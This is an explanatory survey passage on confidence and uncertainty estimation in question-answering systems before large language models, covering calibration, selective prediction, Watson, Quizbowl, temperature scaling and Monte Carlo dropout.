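# Uncertainty in question answering before large language models: classification methods and their limits

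## What it means for a question-answering system to know when it may be wrong

Question answering is the part of natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language) that builds systems to answer questions in ordinary words. These systems all make mistakes, and a wrong answer usually looks no different from a right one. Researchers therefore try to give each answer a number that is higher when the answer is more likely to be right, so that a person or another program can decide whether to use it. In this literature, saying that a system "knows when it may be wrong" means only that this number predicts its errors well.

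Before large language models became the usual way to answer questions, most research on uncertainty in question answering simplified the task by having the system choose an answer from a closed list, such as the options of an exam question or the phrases of a passage, rather than write its own. The probability the system assigned to its choice served as its confidence. This made question answering a form of classification, the problem of sorting an input into one of several classes, so researchers could use the confidence methods that already existed for classifiers.

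"Before large language models" here means roughly until 2022, although researchers were already testing text-generating models on closed lists of candidate answers in 2020. The older evaluation measures also remain in use. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) survey uncertainty methods for current language models in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* and find that most work still judges a method by how well its score predicts whether an answer is correct.

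### One question in three formats

*QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021), a survey of question-answering datasets, illustrates the main formats with the question "When was Einstein born?" and the evidence "Einstein was born in 1879". In the multiple-choice format, the system picks between 1879 and 1880. In the extractive format, it marks a span of the passage, here the fifth token (a token is a word or a piece of a word). In the free-form format, it writes "1879" itself, but it could also write "March 1879", "the late 1870s" or "1897".

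The survey also includes a categorical format, for questions such as whether Einstein was born in 1880, where every question has the same possible answers. In datasets of questions about images, the only permitted answers are often those in the training data. Prediction is then literally classification, and the system cannot correctly answer a question whose answer never appeared in training.

Extractive questions are easy to grade, but they can only cover what the passage states outright. Multiple-choice questions can also cover what the passage implies, but they test very little if the wrong options are weak. Free-form questions can be about anything, but they are hard to grade because the reference answer is rarely the only acceptable one. Rogers and colleagues found that the free-form format had not been very popular as of their survey.

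The difficulty of grading answers also shaped the research on confidence. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) studied models that could write free-form answers, and considered testing them that way. They left out free-form datasets because a paraphrase of a correct answer is still correct, and they had no good way to recognise paraphrases. Checking a confidence score requires first marking the answers right or wrong, so this literature kept to closed lists of answers partly because they were easier to grade.

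### From scores to a confidence

A neural network that classifies first gives each class a raw score z, known as a logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j)), with the sum running over all classes j.

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. If the network scores "1879" at 2 and "1880" at 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

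A language model applies the same function over and over. At each step its classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the softmax gives a probability for each of them as the next token. The probability of a whole answer, its sequence probability, is the product of these steps:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Suppose the answer is "14 March 1879" and the model gives its three tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, each conditional on the tokens before it. The probability of the sequence is their product, 0.68. Adding another token cannot raise it.

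*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) states the reduction to classification in a general form. Each input x has a candidate set Y(x), the closed list of answers the system may choose from. A model f assigns each candidate y a probability f(y | x), and these probabilities sum to one over the set. The system returns the most probable candidate, ŷ = arg max f(y | x), and a confidence score c. The simplest choice for c is that candidate's probability, f(ŷ | x), called MaxProb. Other methods keep the same ŷ but compute c differently, for instance by running the network several times and comparing the results.

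In multiple choice, Y(x) is the list of options. In extractive question answering, it is every span of the passage. The five-token Einstein sentence has 15 spans, and a 100-token passage has 5,050. Jiang and colleagues found that scoring them all with a language model took too much computation, so they kept only the most promising spans. Free-form answers have no such list. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Uncertainty in Natural Language Processing* that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10²² strings of five tokens, and many of them are different wordings of one answer.

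A generative model can take part in the reduction if someone supplies the candidates. Jiang and colleagues computed the sequence probability of each candidate and divided it by the total over the list. This division changes what the confidence means. Suppose a model gives "1879" a sequence probability of 0.02 and "1880" one of 0.005, with the remaining 97.5% spread over everything else it might write. After division, the two candidates have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. The 0.80 is a reasonable estimate of how likely "1879" is if the answer is one of these two, but it carries no information about whether the answer is one of them. If the list had offered only 1880 and 1881, their probabilities would also have added up to one.

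Near-identical candidate answers can also split the probability between them. One example question in that study is what type of person cannot be credited with civil disobedience. T5, a text-generating model from Google, assigned a probability of 0.91 to the span "public official", which was wrong, and 0.01 to "public officials", which the method counts as a separate answer.

Confidence and uncertainty differ slightly, although many papers use the words interchangeably. Liang and colleagues reserve "confidence" for the belief that a particular answer is correct, and "uncertainty" for how spread out the model's predictions are. A common measure of spread is entropy, H = −Σ p · log p, which is highest when all candidates are equally likely. Suppose one question has two candidates with probability 0.5 each, and another has a top candidate with 0.5 and five others with 0.1 each. MaxProb is 0.5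 for both questions, but the entropy (with natural logarithms) is 0.69 for the first and 1.50 for the second.

### Answering some questions and abstaining on others

The most direct use of a confidence score is selective prediction, which means withholding answers whose confidence falls below a threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) defines a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f gives the answer and g determines whether the system releases it. The system returns f(x) if g(x) = 1 and "don't know" if g(x) = 0. Usually, g(x) is 1 exactly when the confidence reaches the threshold.

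Two quantities describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) expresses both through simple counts. With C right answers and E wrong ones out of N questions,

coverage = (C + E) / N and risk = E / (C + E).

A system that never answers has zero coverage, and its risk is undefined rather than zero.

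A small example will serve for the rest of these measures. A system answers five questions, with confidence 0.95 (right), 0.90 (right), 0.80 (wrong), 0.60 (right) and 0.40 (wrong). Lowering the threshold lets the answers through one at a time:

| Threshold | Answers given | Coverage | Accuracy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 1 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 2 | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 60% | 67% | 33% |
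| 0.50 | 4 | 80% | 75% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 5 | 100% | 60% | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. Risk usually rises with coverage, but not at every step. In this example, it falls from 33% to 25% when coverage extends from the wrong answer at 0.80 to the right one at 0.60.

Researchers summarize the curve in two ways. One is to set a required accuracy and read off the coverage. If users require 80% accuracy, this system can answer 40% of the questions, and if they accept 75%, it can answer twice as many. The other is to take the area under the curve, where lower is better. Averaging the five risks in the table gives about 0.20. An ideal ordering, with the three right answers on top, would give 0.13, and a random ordering would give 0.40 on average. Even the ideal ordering cannot reach zero, because two of the five answers are wrong. The area therefore depends on both the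 quality of the confidence score and the system's accuracy, so a comparison between two systems has to account for any difference in their accuracy.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, removes the effect of accuracy. The curve plots the share of right answers that pass the threshold against the share of wrong answers that pass it. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) interprets the area, as most people now do, as the probability that a right answer has a higher score than a wrong one. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 50%. The example has three right answers and two wrong ones, which make six pairs. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except the one where it scores 0.60 and the wrong answer scores 0.80, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

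### Ranking and calibration

Everything in the last few paragraphs depends only on the order of the scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv state as an assumption of their method that the confidence function only has to rank predictions and need not be a probability. A weather forecaster has to meet a stricter requirement, which is that it should rain on about 80% of the days given an 80% chance of rain. The corresponding property of a classifier is called calibration.

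Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as follows. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, because few predictions share precisely the same confidence. The standard workaround sorts predictions into M bins of equal width by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, bin by bin, and a perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each bin Bₘ by its share of the n predictions:

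ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|.

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) used ten bins to test language classifiers. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also uses ten bins, and applies expected calibration error (ECE) and the area under the risk-coverage curve to current language models, including on four-option medical questions.

In the five-answer example, the average confidence is 0.73 and the accuracy is 0.60, so the system is overconfident overall. With ten bins, each answer has its own bin, the gaps are 0.05, 0.10, 0.80, 0.40 and 0.40, and the ECE is 0.35. With two bins, split at 0.5, the ECE drops to 0.13, because the wrong answer at 0.80 shares a bin with three right ones and their errors partly cancel. Five answers are far too few for a real test, but the example shows that an ECE means little without the number of bins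 and the sample size.

Halving every confidence gives 0.475, 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. The order is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 5/6 and the risk-coverage curve is identical, provided the operator halves the thresholds too. But the average confidence falls to 0.365 while accuracy stays at 0.60, so the overconfident system becomes underconfident, and the ten-bin ECE rises from 0.35 to 0.475. Conversely, a system that assigns 0.60 to all five answers is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but its AUROC is one half and its confidences are useless for deciding which questions to skip.

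For this reason, studies often report both kinds of measure. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses AUROC and coverage at a fixed risk to assess the ranking, and ECE to assess the scores as probabilities. The difference also explains why Hendrycks and Gimpel called softmax probabilities misleading as direct measures of confidence but still recommended them for detecting errors.

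Whether calibration matters in practice depends on how the confidence score is used. An operator who can tune the threshold on past data needs only a good ranking. Calibration matters when the threshold is instead set by how harmful a mistake is. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores a right answer at 1 − τ, a wrong one at −τ and an abstention at zero, where τ expresses that harm. If c is the true probability of being right, the expected score for answering is c(1 − τ) − (1 − c)τ, or c − τ, so a calibrated system can answer whenever its confidence exceeds τ. At τ = 0.5, the original system in the example would answer four questions. The halved version would answer none, since its highest confidence is 0.475, although it ranks the answers equally well.

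Miscalibration preserves the ranking of answers when it distorts all confidence scores in the same way, but a model that is miscalibrated on some examples and not on others will also rank them badly, as Kamath and colleagues note. Suppose the first two answers in the example came from a different kind of question, on which the system's confidence is halved, while the other three keep their scores. The wrong answer at 0.80 then ranks above every right one, and the AUROC falls from 5/6 to 1/2. A mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions can produce this kind of uneven distortion.

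### Ignorance and chance

A system can have low confidence for different reasons. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, explain the main distinction by comparing the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might say fifty-fifty to both, but they could look up the word in a dictionary, while no amount of study would settle the coin toss. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the data itself, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a person's or model's lack of knowledge and could be removed with more information.

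*A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) classes uncertainty about tomorrow's temperature as aleatoric and uncertainty about a fact missing from the training data as epistemic. Uncertainty from ambiguous questions is usually classed as aleatoric. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that even a perfect model could not resolve it. Rogers and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly half the questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, are ambiguous.

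A single probability distribution over candidate answers cannot separate uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The probability of heads is one half for both. Some methods therefore gather several predictions for the same input, from repeated runs or separately trained networks, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of ignorance.

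The division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman themselves stress that it depends on the setting, since uncertainty that is irreducible with one set of measurements may vanish when someone adds another. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that the popular definitions contradict each other. They imagine a learner that has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two hypotheses, one under which the answer is certainly yes and one under which it is certainly no. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the surviving hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of them. They add that the uncertainty caused by an ambiguous question stops being irreducible once the system can ask the user what was meant. Most systems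 in the older literature could not ask, so the distinction holds up better for them, at least as a way of describing where errors come from.

Recognizing that a passage doesn't contain the answer to a question is different from recognizing that a particular model would get the answer wrong. Kamath and colleagues tested whether skill at one task carries over to the other, and found that it hardly does. They used SQuAD 2.0, which adds unanswerable questions to SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia passages. They took a model trained only on answerable questions and declared a question unanswerable whenever confidence fell below the best threshold they could find. This method scored 53.1% on SQuAD 2.0 when MaxProb measured confidence, and 54.0% when they used a calibrator, a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes. The majority baseline, which gives the same response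 every time, scores 48.9%.

Training on unanswerable questions did little for selective prediction. With the calibrator, the area under the risk-coverage curve (in percent, lower is better) went from 18.47 to 18.38. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 closely resemble the answerable ones, and a model trained only on answerable questions gets all of them wrong. The unfamiliar questions in the selective prediction test looked quite different from the training data, but the model answered a fair share of them correctly.

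## Judging candidate answers: from Chow's rule to Watson and Quizbowl

The idea that a classifier should sometimes decline to answer is much older than neural question answering. Kamath and colleagues trace it to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that recognize written characters. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) then derived the best rule for rejecting uncertain cases and a general relation between a system's rejection rate and its error rate.

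The rule follows from comparing two costs. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1 and abstaining costs d. If the top candidate has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining always costs d. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ d, so the system should answer when

p ≥ 1 − d.

With an abstention penalty of d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. Answering with a candidate that has probability 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.1, which is half the penalty, so the system should answer. With a candidate at 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3, so the system should abstain. If d is high enough, the system should never abstain. On a four-option question, this happens once d reaches 0.75, because the best option always has a probability of at least 0.25.

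The error rate is tied to the rejection rate because an answer right at the threshold has probability d of being wrong. At d = 0.2, rejecting another 1% of questions just past the threshold removes wrong answers to 0.2% of all questions and right answers to 0.8%. Adding up such steps gives the error rate from the rejection rates, without anyone marking the answers.

All of this assumes that the probabilities are correct. The overconfident system from the earlier example answered five questions with confidence 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 and got the third and fifth wrong. At d = 0.2 it answers the first three and abstains on the other two, for a total loss of 1.4. Abstaining on all five would have given a loss of 1.0, and a threshold of 0.85 would have given 0.6. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a paper on pattern recognition, shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated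 probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds suit problems with a few fixed classes, such as classifying the remote-sensing images in the paper's experiments, better than question answering, where the candidates usually change with every question.

### Validating a proposed answer

Early systems for open-domain questions (questions on any subject, with no passage supplied) were pipelines in which one component searched documents, another extracted candidate answers, and an answer validation component judged whether a candidate was right. They had no single model whose probability could be used in Chow's rule. Magnini, Negri and colleagues (2002), in *Is It the Right Answer*, built a validator from web page counts, assuming that a right answer appears near the question's keywords more often than chance would predict.

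Their program removes function words from the question, adds synonyms and verb forms, and picks out the part of the candidate that has the expected type, such as a date or a place. It then asks a search engine, AltaVista, how many pages contain the question's keywords Q, how many contain the answer A, and how many contain both close together. One of the three scores they tried, pointwise mutual information, is

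score = hits(Q near A) · N / (hits(Q) · hits(A)),

where N is the largest number of pages the engine could return. A score of 1 means that Q and A appear together about as often as they would by chance.

For the question "Which river in US is known as Big Muddy?", no pages matched all the keywords, so the program dropped words until the remaining three, "US", "Big" and "Muddy", matched 28 pages. "Mississippi River" then scored 55.5 and "Mississippi" 11.8, while every wrong candidate scored below 1. The validator separated the right answers from the wrong ones for this question, but it gave two names for the same river very different scores.

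Magnini and colleagues tested the method on 2,726 question-answer pairs from the 2001 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US evaluation of search and question-answering systems. Their best variant agreed with the human judges on 81% of the pairs, compared with 53% for a baseline that accepted any answer found in the top ten retrieved documents. The test somewhat favored the method, because it included up to three right and three wrong answers per question, and the best variant set its threshold relative to the highest-scoring candidate. Magnini and colleagues warn that this threshold may work less well when right answers are rarer, as they are in the raw output of a candidate extractor.

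A validator of this kind also scores each candidate separately. In 2007, Ko, Si and Nyberg proposed a probabilistic framework for choosing among candidates. *Combining Evidence with a Probabilistic Framework for Answer Ranking and Answer Merging* extends that work, using both the evidence for each candidate and the correlation between candidates.

### Credit for unanswered questions

A validator can also find that no candidate is good enough, but ordinary accuracy gives a system no reason to abstain, since a blank scores the same as a mistake. Two European shared tasks, in which many teams ran their systems on the same questions, changed this. They were ResPubliQA in 2009 and QA4MRE, a series of multiple-choice reading tests that began with the edition covered by Peñas, Hovy and colleagues (2011), in *Overview of QA4MRE at CLEF 2011*, and ran until 2013. Their scoring rule was c@1, which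 Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, define as

c@1 = (C + U · C/n) / n,

where C is the number of right answers, U the number of unanswered questions and n the total. Each unanswered question earns partial credit equal to the system's overall accuracy, C/n. A system that answers everything gets its ordinary accuracy, and one that answers nothing gets zero.

Two Romanian-language entries from 2009 show the effect. One system answered 237 of 500 questions correctly and 156 incorrectly, and left 107 blank. The other answered 236 correctly and 264 incorrectly. Both have an accuracy of 0.47, but the first has a c@1 of 0.58 and the second has a c@1 of 0.47.

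Peñas and Rodrigo considered simpler rules and rejected them. Scoring +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a blank ranks systems exactly as if half of every system's blanks were right, regardless of the system's quality. Giving blanks the accuracy of the answered questions would let a system earn a perfect score by answering only one question it was sure of.

Still, c@1 penalizes wrong answers only mildly. Answering a question left blank raises the expected score whenever the probability of being right exceeds C / (n + U − 1). For the first Romanian system, this threshold is 237/606, or 0.39, far below the 0.8 that Chow's rule requires when the penalty for abstaining is 0.2. Because the threshold depends on the system's own results, c@1 does not correspond to any fixed penalty for a mistake.

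### How Watson turned evidence into a confidence

IBM built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which three contestants compete to answer each clue. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's total and a wrong one subtracts it, so if we ignore the opponents, answering raises the player's expected total when the probability of being right is above one half. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, estimated that a competitive system would have to answer about 70% of the questions with more than 80% precision, in three seconds or less. Precision is the share of given answers that are right, which equals one minus the risk, and the percentage of questions answered is the coverage.

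Watson assembled a new set of candidate answers for every clue because no ready-made list would have been enough. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 different words for the kind of thing the clue asked for, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver", and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. To find candidates, Watson parsed the clue, searched a stored collection of encyclopedias, news articles and other texts, and extracted titles and names from the results. This gave several hundred candidates, and the right answer was among the top 250 for about 85% of questions. Later steps could not recover an answer that the search had missed altogether.

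A quick filter then cut the list to about 100 candidates. Watson searched again for each candidate, adding it to the query, and more than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. One clue was "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and one retrieved passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Programs that matched words gave "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly the same score, but a program that compared grammatical and logical structure scored "Nixon" higher, since the clue describes the person who received the pardon. Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about someone who took a job in 1594, they ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

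Many candidates were different names for the same thing. Gondek, Lally and colleagues (2012), in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA*, give the example of "John F. Kennedy", "J.F.K." and "Kennedy", which would otherwise compete. Watson compared candidates in pairs, using rules for word endings, patterns for the names of people and places, and tables of aliases taken from Wikipedia. When two matched, it pooled their evidence before computing a confidence. The order matters because sources that use different names may provide different evidence. If a clue asks for a president from Massachusetts, one source may show that "John F. Kennedy" was a president and another that "Jack Kennedy" came from Massachusetts, and only the merged candidate is supported by both facts.

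Merging could also do harm. If Watson wrongly merged "J.F.K." with "John F. Kennedy International Airport" and answered with the airport, it would lose a question it had got right. It therefore normally kept whichever name had ranked higher before the merger. In a practice game, it merged "sword" with "Excalibur" and answered "sword", then gave "Excalibur" when the host asked for something more specific. About a decade before researchers began grouping language models' sampled answers by meaning, Watson had a way to handle answers that differed only in wording, although its rules and tables suited short names better than whole sentences.

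The final confidence came from logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + Σ βₘ · xₘ))).

Each xₘ is one feature of a question-candidate pair, usually the output of a scoring program, and each βₘ is the weight the model learned for it. A weighted sum of 0 gives a confidence of 0.50, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The team fitted the weights on about 25,000 past questions, which yielded 5.7 million pairs with 550 features each. Wrong candidates outnumbered right ones by about 94 to 1. Gondek and colleagues also tried neural networks, decision trees and several other methods, but logistic regression consistently worked better.

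Watson classified each question-candidate pair as right or wrong separately, rather than applying a softmax over the candidate set, so the confidences did not have to add up to one, and all of them could be low when the search had missed the right answer. The model could still compare candidates because each feature had a second version that measured how far the candidate was above or below the average for that question. For example, being a country is much stronger evidence when only one candidate is a country than when most of them are. Watson applied such models in seven successive phases, one of which reconsidered only the five best candidates.

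Watson then decided whether to buzz by weighing the confidence of its best candidate together with the state of the game. Ferrucci and colleagues left the game out when they measured the system, and simply varied the confidence threshold:

| System or player | Questions answered | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQUANT, IBM's earlier system | 5% | 47% |
| PIQUANT | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
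| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Typical *Jeopardy!* winners | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, 74-game winner in 2004 | 62% | 92% |

The human figures are not directly comparable with Watson's, because a contestant could answer only after beating the others to the buzzer, while Watson had no competition in these tests. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, reports that Watson beat two human champions in a match in January 2011.

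Ferrucci and colleagues also compared two simple baselines, text search and database lookup. Text search found more right answers overall, but its scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Database lookup gave more reliable confidence scores on the few clues it could handle.

Gondek and colleagues found that their refinements to a single round of logistic regression raised accuracy by 4.5 points, and precision when answering 70% of questions by 5.9 points. Better treatment of missing evidence accounted for 2.4 points of the accuracy gain. Merging was one of several changes that added the last 1.6 points, and the experiment did not isolate its effect.

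### Deciding when to interrupt

*Jeopardy!* contestants must wait for the host to finish reading the clue. In Quizbowl, a quiz game for school and university teams, players can interrupt a question at any word, and its clues run from obscure to easy. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong interruption loses 5. With no opponent and no option to wait, a player would gain points on average by answering whenever the probability of being right was above one third. In a real game, waiting for another word may make the answer clearer, but gives the opponent time to buzz first.

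*Quizbowl* (Rodriguez, Feng and colleagues, 2019) divided the task between two models. One of them, the guesser, is a classifier over about 25,000 known answers, each matched to a Wikipedia page, so that "Second Vatican Council" and "Vatican II" belong to one class. This settles differences in wording in advance, but it also means the guesser can only choose from these answers. For 17.9% of the test questions, the answer had never appeared in training, so the guesser could not give it.

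The buzzer is a second classifier that decides after each word whether to answer. It receives the guesser's ten highest scores, the gaps between them and their changes since the previous word. If the top guess jumps from the Hope Diamond to a dinosaur to the Tennis Court Oath, the latest guess is probably wrong, whatever its score. Rodriguez and colleagues trained the buzzer to predict whether the current guess was right, using questions that were not in the guesser's training data. Kamath and colleagues later used a similar model, called a calibrator, for systems that read passages.

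Using one neural guesser throughout, Rodriguez and colleagues compared two trained buzzers with a fixed threshold on the top probability. "Expected wins" in the table estimates the chance of beating an average human player, based on records of people playing online:

| Buzzer | Expected wins | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.013 | −9.98 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.272 | −2.31 |
| Recurrent network, which also remembers earlier steps | 0.302 | −1.01 |
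| Ideal buzzer that knows when the guess is right | 0.502 | 2.19 |

Even the better of the two trained buzzers had a negative score, and comparison with the ideal buzzer shows that much of the shortfall came from timing rather than the guesses. In live play, an early version of the system lost 145–345 to a strong human team in 2016, and a redesigned version won 260–215 in 2017. The winning version combined the recurrent buzzer with a guesser that used text search instead of a neural network.

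The fixed threshold failed mainly by buzzing too early. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to the poor calibration of neural networks, but they had tuned the threshold on held-out questions, which should have compensated for any constant overconfidence. A more likely cause is that the same probability was less reliable after one sentence of a question than after five. The trained buzzers could allow for this because they saw how the guesses had developed, so their advantage came from extra information as well as better use of the guesser's probabilities.

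## Softmax confidence, temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, 2016 to 2019

The fixed-threshold buzzer in Quizbowl relied on MaxProb, the softmax probability of the top class. Between 2015 and 2017, researchers proposed four ways of handling that probability: using it unchanged, rescaling it, averaging it over several runs of one network, or averaging it over several networks. Most of the original experiments used images or numerical data, but the methods need only a list of classes with probabilities, so they carried over easily to language.

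### Confidence from a single prediction

Softmax probabilities tend to be high partly because the formula exponentiates the scores. If the gap between two scores grows from 2 to 4, the top probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%.

They therefore asked whether MaxProb is at least lower when the classifier is wrong. They trained ordinary classifiers, separated the right test predictions from the wrong ones, and computed the AUROC of MaxProb. The results for text were:

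| Task | Error rate | Average confidence when wrong | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 74% | 82% |
| Newsgroup posts, 15 subjects | 7.3% | 53% | 89% |
| Reuters news, 6 subjects | 2.5% | 77% | 89% |
| Reuters news, 40 subjects | 7.6% | 62% | 91% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 71% | 96% |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 69% | 89% |

Wrong answers had high confidence everywhere, but right answers usually had higher confidence still. MaxProb costs nothing extra, since the classifier computes it anyway.

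The AUROC somewhat overstates how well the method works in practice, because it ignores how rare errors are. Hendrycks and Gimpel also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes this into account. For the newspaper tagger, the AUROC was 96% but this area was 51%. Averaged over different levels of strictness, only about half of the tags that MaxProb flagged as errors were wrong. Random flagging would have scored 3.7%.

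MaxProb can also pick out inputs unlike the training data. When 12 Reuters subjects were left out of training, it separated their stories from the familiar ones with an AUROC of 95%. With 5 newsgroup subjects left out, the AUROC was 75%. For the newspaper tagger, the AUROC for separating weblog words from newspaper words was only 61%, and the tagger's average confidence on the weblogs was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that weblogs are hard to detect because their style is unusually close to that of newswire. MaxProb has nevertheless lasted as a baseline, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) calls it general-purpose and "nontrivial to surpass".

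Temperature scaling tries to correct the softmax confidence itself. Guo and colleagues trace overconfidence to the usual training objective, the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes a network by −log p when it gives the correct class probability p. Once the network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce this penalty by becoming more confident. In one of their runs on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training while the network's probability estimates got worse, as measured by log-likelihood on the same test images. Deeper and wider networks also tended to have a higher expected calibration error (ECE), although Guo and colleagues do not claim to have shown the cause.

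Their remedy divides every score by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

confidence = maxₖ exp(z(k)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T).

Dividing the scores by a temperature of T = 1 changes nothing. For scores of 2 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 0.88 to 0.73, and as T grows further the probabilities approach an even split. The developer leaves the network unchanged and chooses the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on a held-out validation set. The search takes a fraction of a second because T is the only number to fit. The division preserves the order of the classes, so the answers and the accuracy stay the same.

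On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. On text, the ECE fell from 6.6% to 1.8% for classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and from 8.0% to 4.1% for classifying newsgroup posts. On Reuters news, where the classifier was already well calibrated, it rose slightly, from 0.85% to 0.91%.

More flexible corrections often did worse. Matrix scaling, for example, multiplies the scores by a full matrix of fitted weights. With 100 classes, Guo and colleagues had to fit more than 10,000 parameters on 5,000 validation images, and the ECE on CIFAR-100 rose to 25.5%. The advantage of temperature scaling was less clear on text. Histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the frequency observed in its bin on the validation set, reached an ECE of 3.6% on the newsgroup posts.

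*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) still calls temperature scaling the simplest and most effective correction after training, in a chapter on encoder classifiers. It adds that the method preserves the ranking of predictions, which is true of the classes within one question. But with three or more classes, the ranking of different questions by confidence can change. Suppose question A has scores of 2, 0 and −20, and question B has scores of 3, 0 and 0. At T = 1, B has the higher confidence, 0.91 against 0.88. At T = 2, A does, 0.73 against 0.69, because B has two competing classes that both gain substantial probability as T rises, while A has only one. With only two classes, the ranking of questions cannot change, so temperature scaling cannot change the risk-coverage curve.

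Guo and colleagues also assume that the validation and test data come from the same distribution. Temperature scaling uses the temperature fitted on familiar questions for unfamiliar ones too, where the network may need a much larger correction.

### Averaging over several networks, real or simulated

A single prediction cannot show whether another network, equally consistent with the training data, would have answered differently. Bayesian neural networks address this by treating the weights w as uncertain. Given training data D, they average the prediction over all possible weights, in proportion to how plausible the data make them:

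p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) · p(w | D) dw.

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a network of useful size, and the approximations available in 2015 usually required special training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, found one in a technique that many developers were already using. Dropout sets randomly chosen units of a network to zero during training, which discourages the network from depending too heavily on any of them. Developers normally switch it off once training ends. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, runs the same input through the network M times, and averages the results:

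p̄(k) = (1/M) · Σ pₘ(k), with the sum running over the M passes.

Each pass drops different units, so it effectively uses a different set of weights. Gal and Ghahramani show that training with dropout approximately fits the resulting distribution over weights to the Bayesian posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities directly to functions. The fit is limited because dropout can sample only versions of the trained network with some units missing.

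Monte Carlo dropout works on any network already trained with dropout, without retraining. It needs M forward passes per input instead of one, although they can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for some of their plots and found that 10 gave a reasonable estimate.

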